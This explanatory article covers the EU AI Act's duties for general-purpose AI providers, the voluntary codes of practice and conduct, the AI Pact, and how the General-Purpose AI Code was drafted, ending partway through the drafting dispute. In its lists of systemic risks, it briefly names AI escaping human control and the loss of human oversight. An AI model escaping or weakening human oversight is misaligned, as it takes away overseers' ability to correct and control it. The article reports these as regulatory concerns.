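# The EU's codes of practice and conduct for general-purpose AI, and how they compare with US and UK voluntary commitments

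## What does the EU AI Act require of general-purpose AI companies, and since when?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Chapter V places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that sets out how companies can meet those duties. The US and UK governments have also sought voluntary commitments from AI companies, but the EU's approach differs mainly in that its Code helps companies meet duties already set by law.

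The duties in Chapter V have bound companies since 2 August 2025, whether or not they signed the voluntary Code. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, could not punish breaches until August 2026.

### Which models the law covers

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products that people use. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the law sorts these systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that ranks job applicants, to uses with little or no risk. A general-purpose model fits none of these levels well, since the same model can summarise novels and screen job applicants. Chapter V therefore imposes duties based on the model itself, however people later use it.

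Article 3(63), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the company puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

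"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as an indicator. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps (floating point operations, or FLOP) used in training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model presumably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on a large dataset. Such a model is small by 2026 standards. A model above the threshold may still fall outside the law if it can do only a narrow job, and a model below it may be covered if it is general enough.

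These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that departs from them takes a risk.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be based anywhere in the world. A model counts as placed on the market if it is made available through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app. The Commission interprets this to include internal use when the model is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

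Many companies adapt models that someone else trained, and the Commission did not want each of them to become a provider. A company that adapts a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the modification would have to take more than 10^24. Even then, the company has to document only its changes and the new training data.

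### When a model has systemic risk

The Act sets heavier duties for a smaller group of models, those with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market. That effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, through the many products that other companies build on the model. The word "specific" excludes harms that ordinary software could cause just as well.

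According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is labelled as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission explains high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the indicator for a general-purpose model.

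Compute is a useful trigger because a developer can count it before anyone tests the finished model, but it is a poor stand-in for capability and gets worse with time. Better training methods let a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can stay under the threshold. As budgets grow, models well behind the frontier cross it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It can do so by a delegated act, a type of secondary rule that needs no new legislation. The text in force on 27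 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25 operations.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks, after its model meets the condition for the label or the provider learns that it will. A company planning a training run large enough to meet that condition may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run is over. If the company does not notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model, it can designate the model itself.

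The provider may use the notification to contest its model's classification as a systemic risk. It has to show, with substantiated arguments, that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides, and if it accepts the arguments, they end only when it notifies the provider. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

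If the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk, its provider can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision, and only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

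### What providers must do

Article 53 contains the duties of all providers. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The Commission's summary of the contents also mentions the model's architecture, its data, and the compute and energy it consumed.
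- Give information to downstream providers, the companies that build their own products on the model, so that they understand what it can and cannot do and can meet their own legal duties.
- Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must detect and respect the reservations by which rightholders opt out of text and data mining, the automated copying of works for analysis.
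- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Regulators get the fullest of these accounts, business customers get a working description, and the public gets only the summary of training content. Providers must also cooperate with the authorities, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the EU market.

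Open-source models are partly exempt. Their providers need not prepare the documentation for authorities or the information for downstream providers, and they need not appoint a representative. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its parameters along with information on its architecture and use. The Commission adds that the release must not be monetised. The reasoning is that outsiders can already learn much of what the documents would contain from an open model. They can learn little about where the training data came from, however, so the copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory for all providers. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

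Providers of models with systemic risk then have four further duties under Article 55, which the European Commission summarises as follows:

- Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at the level of the whole EU, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
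- Track and document serious incidents, and report them with possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities without undue delay.
- Protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, against theft among other things.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the large-scale harms the Commission has in mind: disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, AI that escapes human control, offensive hacking, the manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. The duties are short and general. The summary gives no figures for how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much, and the Code is meant to fill this gap. A provider may follow the Code or satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

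### Who supervises

The AI Office, part of the Commission, directly supervises providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities police most other AI. The office also oversees systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Its resources are modest for the task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers began.

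The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises on how to apply the Act. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Board and the Commission assessed whether the Code was adequate. The Commission approved the text on 1 August 2025.

The Scientific Panel is a group of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and a "qualified alert" from the panel can lead the Commission to designate a model. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment to two-year terms on 1 June 2026. The duties had applied for ten months by then, so there was no panel to raise an alert for most of the first year. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn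 of 2026.

### The calendar

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers, for models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of providers, for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, for example in recruitment or credit scoring |
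| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems in regulated products, for example medical devices |

The first three dates come from the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. Under these dates, a company has until August 2027 to bring a model it released in June 2025 into compliance, but a successor released in September 2025 had to comply immediately.

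In the year between the obligations taking effect and enforcement beginning, providers of the most advanced models already had to notify the Commission and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office received information from these providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The office said it would treat providers that had signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls this year a "grace period", which fairly describes the delay in enforcement but is misleading about the law, since the obligations already applied.

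Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require measures to reduce risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It says it still prefers to start with dialogue and to use these formal powers only when dialogue is not enough.

The last two dates in the table come from the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as the enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products were due a year later. The recitals to the package's official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as reasons for the postponement. White &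 Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets out the new dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they are fixed, so a further delay in the standards would not move them.

Headlines about a postponed AI Act therefore concern high-risk systems. As the law firm Steptoe observed, the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's powers over those models began on schedule, six days after the amendments took effect.

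## What is the difference between a code of practice and a code of conduct?

Under the AI Act, a code of practice explains how companies can meet their existing legal duties. A code of conduct contains requirements that companies choose to take on beyond what the law imposes. Both are voluntary, but a provider that does not sign the General-Purpose AI Code must still meet its legal duties in some other way, whereas a company can ignore a code of conduct without breaking any rule.

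People often confuse the two names. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, calls the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content a "code of conduct". The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, adds to the confusion. Companies use its "codes of conduct" to help show that they meet binding duties, so those codes work more like the AI Act's codes of practice.

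### Self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation

In self-regulation, firms write and enforce their own rules. In direct regulation, lawmakers or public authorities write and enforce the rules. Co-regulation combines the two. The law sets the duty, a negotiated text sets out how to meet it, and an authority checks the result. The table places the AI Act's main instruments on this scale.

| Instrument | Is there a legal duty behind it? | Who writes the text? | Who checks? | Type |
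|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans and high-risk rules in the AI Act | Yes | EU lawmakers | National authorities and the AI Office | Direct regulation |
| Template for the public summary of training content | Yes | AI Office | AI Office | Direct regulation |
| Harmonised standards | Yes | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | National authorities and the AI Office | Co-regulation |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Yes | Independent experts, with input from companies and others | AI Office | Co-regulation |
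| Code of practice on AI-generated content | Yes | Independent experts, with input from companies and others | National authorities and the AI Office | Co-regulation |
| Codes of conduct under Article 95 | No | Companies or their associations | Whoever the drafters choose | Self-regulation |
| AI Pact pledges | Not at the time of the pledge, in most cases | AI Office, after feedback from companies | Nobody; companies report on themselves | Self-regulation, with a public sponsor |

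These categories can be hard to tell apart. The Act lists the training summary among the subjects for a code of practice, but the AI Office wrote the template for it, and every provider has to use that template whether or not it signed the Code. The AI Pact is the hardest to classify because a public authority wrote its pledges, but it is still self-regulation because no authority can penalise a company for breaking them.

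### Codes of conduct under Article 95

According to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 95 Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements*, the AI Office and the member states must encourage and facilitate codes of conduct but do not have to write them. Individual providers, deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work), or associations that represent them write the codes. Civil society groups and academics may take part, and one code can cover several systems that serve similar purposes.

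Article 95 provides for codes of conduct with two aims. Some would apply all or part of the requirements for high-risk systems to systems that are not high-risk. Those requirements include risk management, good-quality data, record-keeping and human oversight. For example, the maker of a customer-service chatbot could promise to test and document it much as the maker of recruitment software must.

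Other codes would set additional requirements for any AI system, whatever its level of risk. The Act suggests these subjects:

- the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI;
- environmental sustainability, including energy-efficient ways of designing, training and using AI;
- AI literacy, meaning the knowledge that people need to develop, operate and use AI;
- inclusive and diverse design, including diverse development teams;
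- the prevention of harm to vulnerable people, with attention to accessibility and gender equality.

Codes of this second sort need clear objectives and performance indicators. A promise to "use less energy" would not be enough, but a target for energy use per query, with a yearly figure to compare against it, would be. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, present the codes as a way to spread trustworthy AI beyond the high-risk category. They also note that general EU product safety law applies to products outside that category, so these products are subject to safety rules even without a code.

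Codes of conduct under Article 95 are not binding under the AI Act because the Act attaches no legal consequences to them. No authority has to approve a code before companies adopt it, and the Commission does not assess whether it is adequate. The only supervision comes from the governance arrangements that the drafters include. Adopting a code also does not make it easier for companies to prove compliance, because the code covers requirements that the law does not impose on them.

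The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed little here. It added small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, to those whose needs the AI Office and member states must consider when they encourage codes. Its change to the Act's AI literacy requirement may matter more. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, and now have to take measures to support its development. That leaves more room for a code of conduct on literacy to go beyond the law.

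Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must evaluate the impact and effectiveness of voluntary codes of conduct by 2 August 2028 and every three years after that. The Omnibus did not amend this duty.

It is unclear whether any organisation had adopted an Article 95 code by late 2026. The article does not require drafters to register a code or notify anyone of it, so one could exist without appearing on an official list. Companies also had little reason to adopt the high-risk rules voluntarily in 2026, because the rules had been postponed and did not yet apply even to the products they were written for.

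### The code of practice on AI-generated content

To prevent deception, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect, and to label deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the content code) covers the marking and labelling duties, but not the chatbot duty.

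Six independent experts led the drafting of the code, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The process began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants and three rounds of consultation. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission gave a favourable opinion on 8 July and the AI Board did so on 9 July, according to Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm.

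The content code's first section covers marking and detection, and is for providers of generative AI systems. Article 50 requires their marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the drafters assumed that no single technique currently meets all four requirements. Signatories therefore generally embed an imperceptible watermark in the content and attach digitally signed metadata, which records the content's origin and reveals tampering. They use both because anyone can strip metadata from a file, and a watermark may not survive heavy editing.

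Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough for it. Lawyers interpret the rule for texts under 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differently. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) treats them as exempt from watermarking, while Gleiss Lutz describes only looser reliability standards.

Signatories must also offer a way to check whether their system produced a given item, generally free of charge. IPTC (2026), the body that sets metadata standards for the news industry, notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each AI company's tool in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools work together, for example by including a public signpost in the content that shows which tool to use. IPTC also concludes that the C2PA standard for recording where a file came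 from is the only existing technology that fits the description of signed metadata, although the drafters did not name it.

Signatories also commit to documenting how they comply, testing their marking and detection tools before putting a system on the market, training the relevant staff and cooperating with the authorities (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

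According to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*, the drafters made optional several measures that were mandatory in the first draft, from December 2025. These include forensic detection, which tries to recognise AI content without relying on a mark. The drafters acknowledged that this technology is not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements. The choice is reasonable, but the compulsory tools only identify content from the signatory's own system, so they cannot detect an unmarked fake made with someone else's.

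The second section covers labelling by deployers, who must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Signatories can use a free EU icon or an equivalent label with the letters "AI", which people must be able to see without clicking. Videos show the label at the start and at regular intervals, and articles show it above or near the headline.

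The disclosure duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Media organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures for this. For satire, fiction and art, deployers must still disclose deepfakes, but in a way that does not spoil the work.

The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that organisations can sign either section or both, but cannot pick individual commitments within a section. Declining to sign is not a breach, but an organisation that declines must show that its own measures are adequate and may receive more requests for information. Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026) notes that even when an organisation signs, the authorities still decide whether it complies.

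The transparency code differs from the General-Purpose AI Code mainly in who supervises compliance. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, but it shares enforcement of the transparency rules with national authorities. A marking method that all these authorities recognise is especially useful, because a company operating across the EU could otherwise have to defend its method to several national authorities.

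The Commission published a first list of more than 180 signatories as the rules began to apply (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, European Commission, 2026). A later version lists 95 signatories for the section on marking and 192 for the section on labelling, and some organisations signed both (European Commission, 2026). About half are small and recent companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section on marking. Signatories of the section on labelling include Lufthansa, the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania.

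A few large companies produce much of the world's AI-generated content, so their signatures give the marking section wide reach. The labelling section has less reach, because any business or public body that publishes a deepfake may have to label it, and 192 signatories are a tiny share of those organisations.

The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Under the Omnibus, providers had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were on the market before August, while newer systems had to comply from the start.

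### What the AI Omnibus changed for codes of practice

Before the Omnibus, the AI Office and the AI Board each assessed whether a code of practice was adequate. The Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act, a formal decision that member states' representatives vote on. This would have given the code "general validity" across the EU. The Act did not define how that status would affect companies that had not signed.

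The Omnibus removed that power from Articles 50 and 56. The Commission now makes and publishes a single assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council justify the change by saying that the codes have "limited legal effect" because they give no presumption of conformity, so they do not need formal approval. Providers can still rely on a code once the Commission has found it adequate.

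The Commission can no longer use general validity to extend a code to companies that did not sign it, but it may still write common rules itself if it finds a code on marking and labelling inadequate. The Omnibus left in place a similar power for general-purpose models. Drafters and companies therefore negotiate knowing that a poor result could lead to direct regulation.

### The AI Pact

The AI Pact is a Commission programme that encourages organisations to prepare for the AI Act before its rules apply. Any organisation can join its network, which holds webinars and exchanges good practice, and companies can also sign voluntary pledges. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced the first signatories on 25 September 2024. The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* page reports more than 3,200 network members and more than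 230 companies with pledges.

According to the European Commission, each company that signs commits to at least these actions:

- adopt a strategy for governing AI and work towards compliance with the Act;
- identify which of its AI systems are likely to count as high-risk;
- promote AI literacy among staff and the ethical development of AI.

More than half of the companies also made pledges on areas such as human oversight, risk mitigation and the labelling of deepfakes. None of these pledges is legally binding. The core pledges mostly concern the use of AI within a company and barely cover the dangers of the most capable models, which may explain why most signatories are banks, telecoms firms, consultancies and software companies. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Apple, Meta or Mistral.

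The Commission invited the companies to report publicly on their progress at an event on 15 December 2025. The companies chose what to disclose, and no authority checked their reports against the pledges. They also told the Commission about difficulties, including late standards and guidance and uncertainty about how the Act fits with other laws. Their feedback contributed to the proposal for the Omnibus, which then postponed the high-risk rules that many of them had pledged to prepare for.

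Companies can sign the pledges until the Act fully applies. If the Commission keeps to that wording, the Pact will stay open until at least August 2028, when the last of the postponed high-risk rules take effect. Meanwhile, fewer of its pledges remain voluntary as the Act makes them legal duties. For example, a company that promised in 2024 to label its deepfakes has had to do so by law since 2 August 2026.

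## Why did the EU choose a code, and how was it written?

EU lawmakers chose a code as a compromise. In December 2023 they agreed that the AI Act would impose duties on the makers of general-purpose models and left the practical detail to a later, voluntary text. Thirteen independent experts then wrote three public drafts of the Code and a final version, which they finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

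### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. The proposal regulated AI according to its use, and few people outside the field had yet used a general-purpose model. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, and the European Parliament were still settling their positions. The Council quickly added a clause on "general purpose AI systems", which would have extended the Act's requirements for high-risk AI to them once the Commission adopted a further act. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and asked for binding requirements on "foundation models", then the usual term for large models, such as GPT-4, on which other companies build products.

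Because the AI Act would take years to apply, Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, and Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, proposed in May 2023 a voluntary code of conduct that companies could follow in the meantime. The G7 countries agreed on their own code of conduct that October. The idea of a stopgap code was therefore already familiar when the Act reached the end of its trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission.

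The negotiators had already settled on a tiered approach, with stricter controls for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest countries, rejected this approach and set out an alternative in a two-page negotiating paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

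The three governments argued that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology, because the risks lie in what people use a system for. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to write a model card, a short document describing a model's size, intended use and limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A new governance body could check the cards, and companies could report one another for breaking the code. The EU would consider sanctions only after an observation period, if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches, and after a study of how best to respond.

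They also opposed a two-tier system, even though the stricter tier would have applied mainly to American companies. According to The Decoder, their reason was that customers might trust smaller European developers less if only the large providers had to follow the rules.

The Parliament reacted angrily. One of its officials called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Euractiv had earlier reported that French opposition put the whole law at risk. Agnès Callamard, head of Amnesty International, accused the three governments of bowing to the technology industry and called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). Other critics blamed pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha in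 Germany and Mistral in France.

Supporters of binding rules also objected that regulating only applications would put much of the burden on companies that cannot fix problems in the underlying model. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can test the tool, but it cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain it. The three governments proposed to address this with model cards, which would have told those companies more about the model but given them no remedy if a card was wrong.

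### The December compromise

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The Parliament secured duties in the law itself, stricter duties for the most capable models, and fines. The three governments lost on all of these, but until a harmonised standard exists, the Act lets companies use a code to show how they meet the duties. It also has a period without fines, as the governments' paper had proposed. The paper would have ended this period only if companies kept breaking the code, whereas the Act ended it on a fixed date, 2 August 2026.

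Neither the Council nor the Parliament had asked for codes of practice in its position. The negotiators added them during the trilogue, which left no public record of who suggested what. The idea most likely came from the November paper, which referred to the draft's article on purely voluntary codes of conduct. The negotiators kept that article, which later became Article 95, and created codes of practice as a separate instrument backed by legal duties.

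A code suited lawmakers who had little time and were regulating a technology that changed every few months. Experts can write a code faster than European standards bodies can agree on a standard, and can revise it without new legislation. The Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models when the Code was published. But using a code also left some political questions to unelected people. Article 56 assigns to the codes "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks" (text reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*), and that phrase caused the worst dispute of the drafting.

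Article 56 also required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. If the code was missing or inadequate, the Commission could set common rules of its own from 2 August 2025.

### Who wrote the Code

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited people to take part and opened a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary, held online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included model developers, companies that build on models, rightsholders, academics and civil society groups. Member states and foreign public bodies were also present. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, gives a higher figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round.

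The participants divided into four working groups:

- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing systemic risk;
- technical measures to reduce systemic risk;
- governance of systemic risk within companies.

The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead the groups. It chose them for their expertise and independence, required them to have no financial interests in the outcome, and did not pay them. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. Most had backgrounds in computer science or AI governance, and only the two who led on copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and the University of Montréal.

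The chairs wrote the Code themselves, which is unusual in EU regulation. Companies or their associations usually write codes of conduct under EU privacy law, and standards bodies have to seek consensus among their members. The chairs had to consider everyone's comments, but they could adopt a rule that most participants opposed. In practice, their freedom was limited because the Code would fail if providers refused to sign it or the Commission refused to approve it.

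After each draft, participants sent written comments and attended working-group meetings. The chairs also met the AI Board and a working group of the European Parliament. Starting on 23 October 2024, they held workshops exclusively for model providers.

MediaLaws harshly criticises this process. Each working group had about 300 members, who could answer online polls, submit questions and fill in a questionnaire, while around ten preselected people spoke at each meeting. No member took part in the writing. The tight schedule favoured organisations with staff to spare, and civil society groups had no equivalent of the providers' workshops.

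The Commission defends the provider workshops on the ground that providers are the Code's main addressees. Article 56 also gives providers a stronger role, since the AI Office may invite them to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". The chairs could also meet other groups privately on request, and the AI Office promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants. This justifies holding workshops for providers but does not explain why the AI Office held none for the people whom the models might harm. Under Article 56, codes should also take account of the interests of "affected persons".

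Others admired the process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes it as transparent and inclusive, and as a source of both good practice and cautionary tales for other governments. The chairs published each draft with notes on what they had changed and often why, which supports some of this praise. The exchanges among the chairs, the companies and the Commission are much harder to see. The chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

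### What changed from draft to draft

| Version | Commitments | Performance indicators | Main list of systemic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | None yet, only measures and sub-measures | None | Six, including large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | 21 | Examples, many with a target of 100% | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | 18 | None | Four, without discrimination |
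| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | 12 | None | The same four |

The chairs received 354 written submissions in the five weeks between the first and second drafts, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The text grew from 36 pages to 66.

Some comments on the first draft quickly changed the code. That draft required companies to give the AI Office the same risk report they used for their own decisions. Respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving any internal research into a model's dangers before staff could begin it. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the decision to release a model, as they explain in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

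Only the second draft included performance indicators, which Article 56 calls for "as appropriate". The chairs offered examples under many of the measures. One was the percentage of a company's identified risks for which it had defined an unacceptable level, and another was the percentage of risk levels for which it had described its safeguards. Both had a target of 100%, but a company could also meet the second target by stating that no safeguards existed yet.

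The AI Office could have learned from these numbers whether a company had filled in its documents, but very little about whether its models were safe. In the third draft the chairs removed them all, told participants not to expect them in the final text, and said that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The chairs of the copyright section moved some of the content into the measures, such as the requirement to describe the copyright policy in a single document. Dropping the indicators probably did little harm to safety, but it removed an easy way to compare signatories, and nothing in the final Code replaced it.

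The number of commitments fell from 21 to 18 and then to 12, but much of the fall came from merging commitments rather than dropping them. For example, the third draft had separate commitments on documentation and public transparency for the most capable models, which the final Code combines into one. Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures under the 12 commitments.

Some promises became weaker. The second draft required companies with the most capable models to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed, but the third required this only where it was necessary to assess and reduce systemic risk. The chairs said the change brought the text closer to the AI Act, although they acknowledged that publication was already common in the industry. CAIDP, an AI policy research group, had already complained that the second draft used the words "are encouraged" 30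 times.

The schedule also slipped. The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February 2025 but published it on 11 March. That draft was supposed to open a short last round, with comments due by 30 March and a final text in May, but the chairs did not finish until July.

The Commission that took office in December 2024 wanted to simplify EU rules and make Europe more competitive in AI, but the chairs were adding detail to a law from the previous term. Several European industries asked the Commission to pause the whole Act. In July 2025 it refused to move the legal deadlines, though it was willing to discuss when the Code would begin to apply and suggested the end of the year.

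### Which risks companies must always assess

The chairs had to turn the Act's broad definition of systemic risk into a list.

The first draft had six risks on its main list, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The second draft had five: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and the loss of human oversight, which now included automated AI research. Signatories would have to treat all five as systemic risks and consider a longer list of other possible risks, including threats to privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

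The AI Office suggested in a note added to that draft that the list might belong in official guidelines rather than in a voluntary code, because the definition of systemic risk has to be the same for every provider, including those that do not sign.

In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs moved discrimination from the main list of risks to an appendix, alongside the other risks to fundamental rights. The appendix listed risks for "potential consideration", from which companies could choose. Of these risks, only discrimination had been on the main list before, though some critics wrote as if all of them had been compulsory. Signatories had promised to consider the others, however, and the third draft dropped that promise.

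The chairs defended the change on legal grounds, saying they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They regarded the other risks as serious but thought other laws dealt with them better, including the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. A short list would also avoid fixing the wrong set of risks while the science was uncertain, and companies could add more later. Each company would have to record its choice of risks in the Model Report it gives the AI Office, so the regulator would at least see any omission.

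Two weeks later, eight of the people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council, and their parties ranged from the centre-right to the Greens. In the letter, published by Fortune (2025), they warned that providers who "adopt more extreme political positions" could distort European elections. They said they had never intended these assessments to be voluntary. They argued that the chairs had confused the test for which models fall under the stricter rules with the list of risks that providers must assess. In their view, high-impact capabilities are one way to decide which models the stricter rules cover, but the provider of any such model must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those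 to rights and democracy.

Civil society organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the European Writers' Council, followed with their own letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They addressed three arguments for the third draft.

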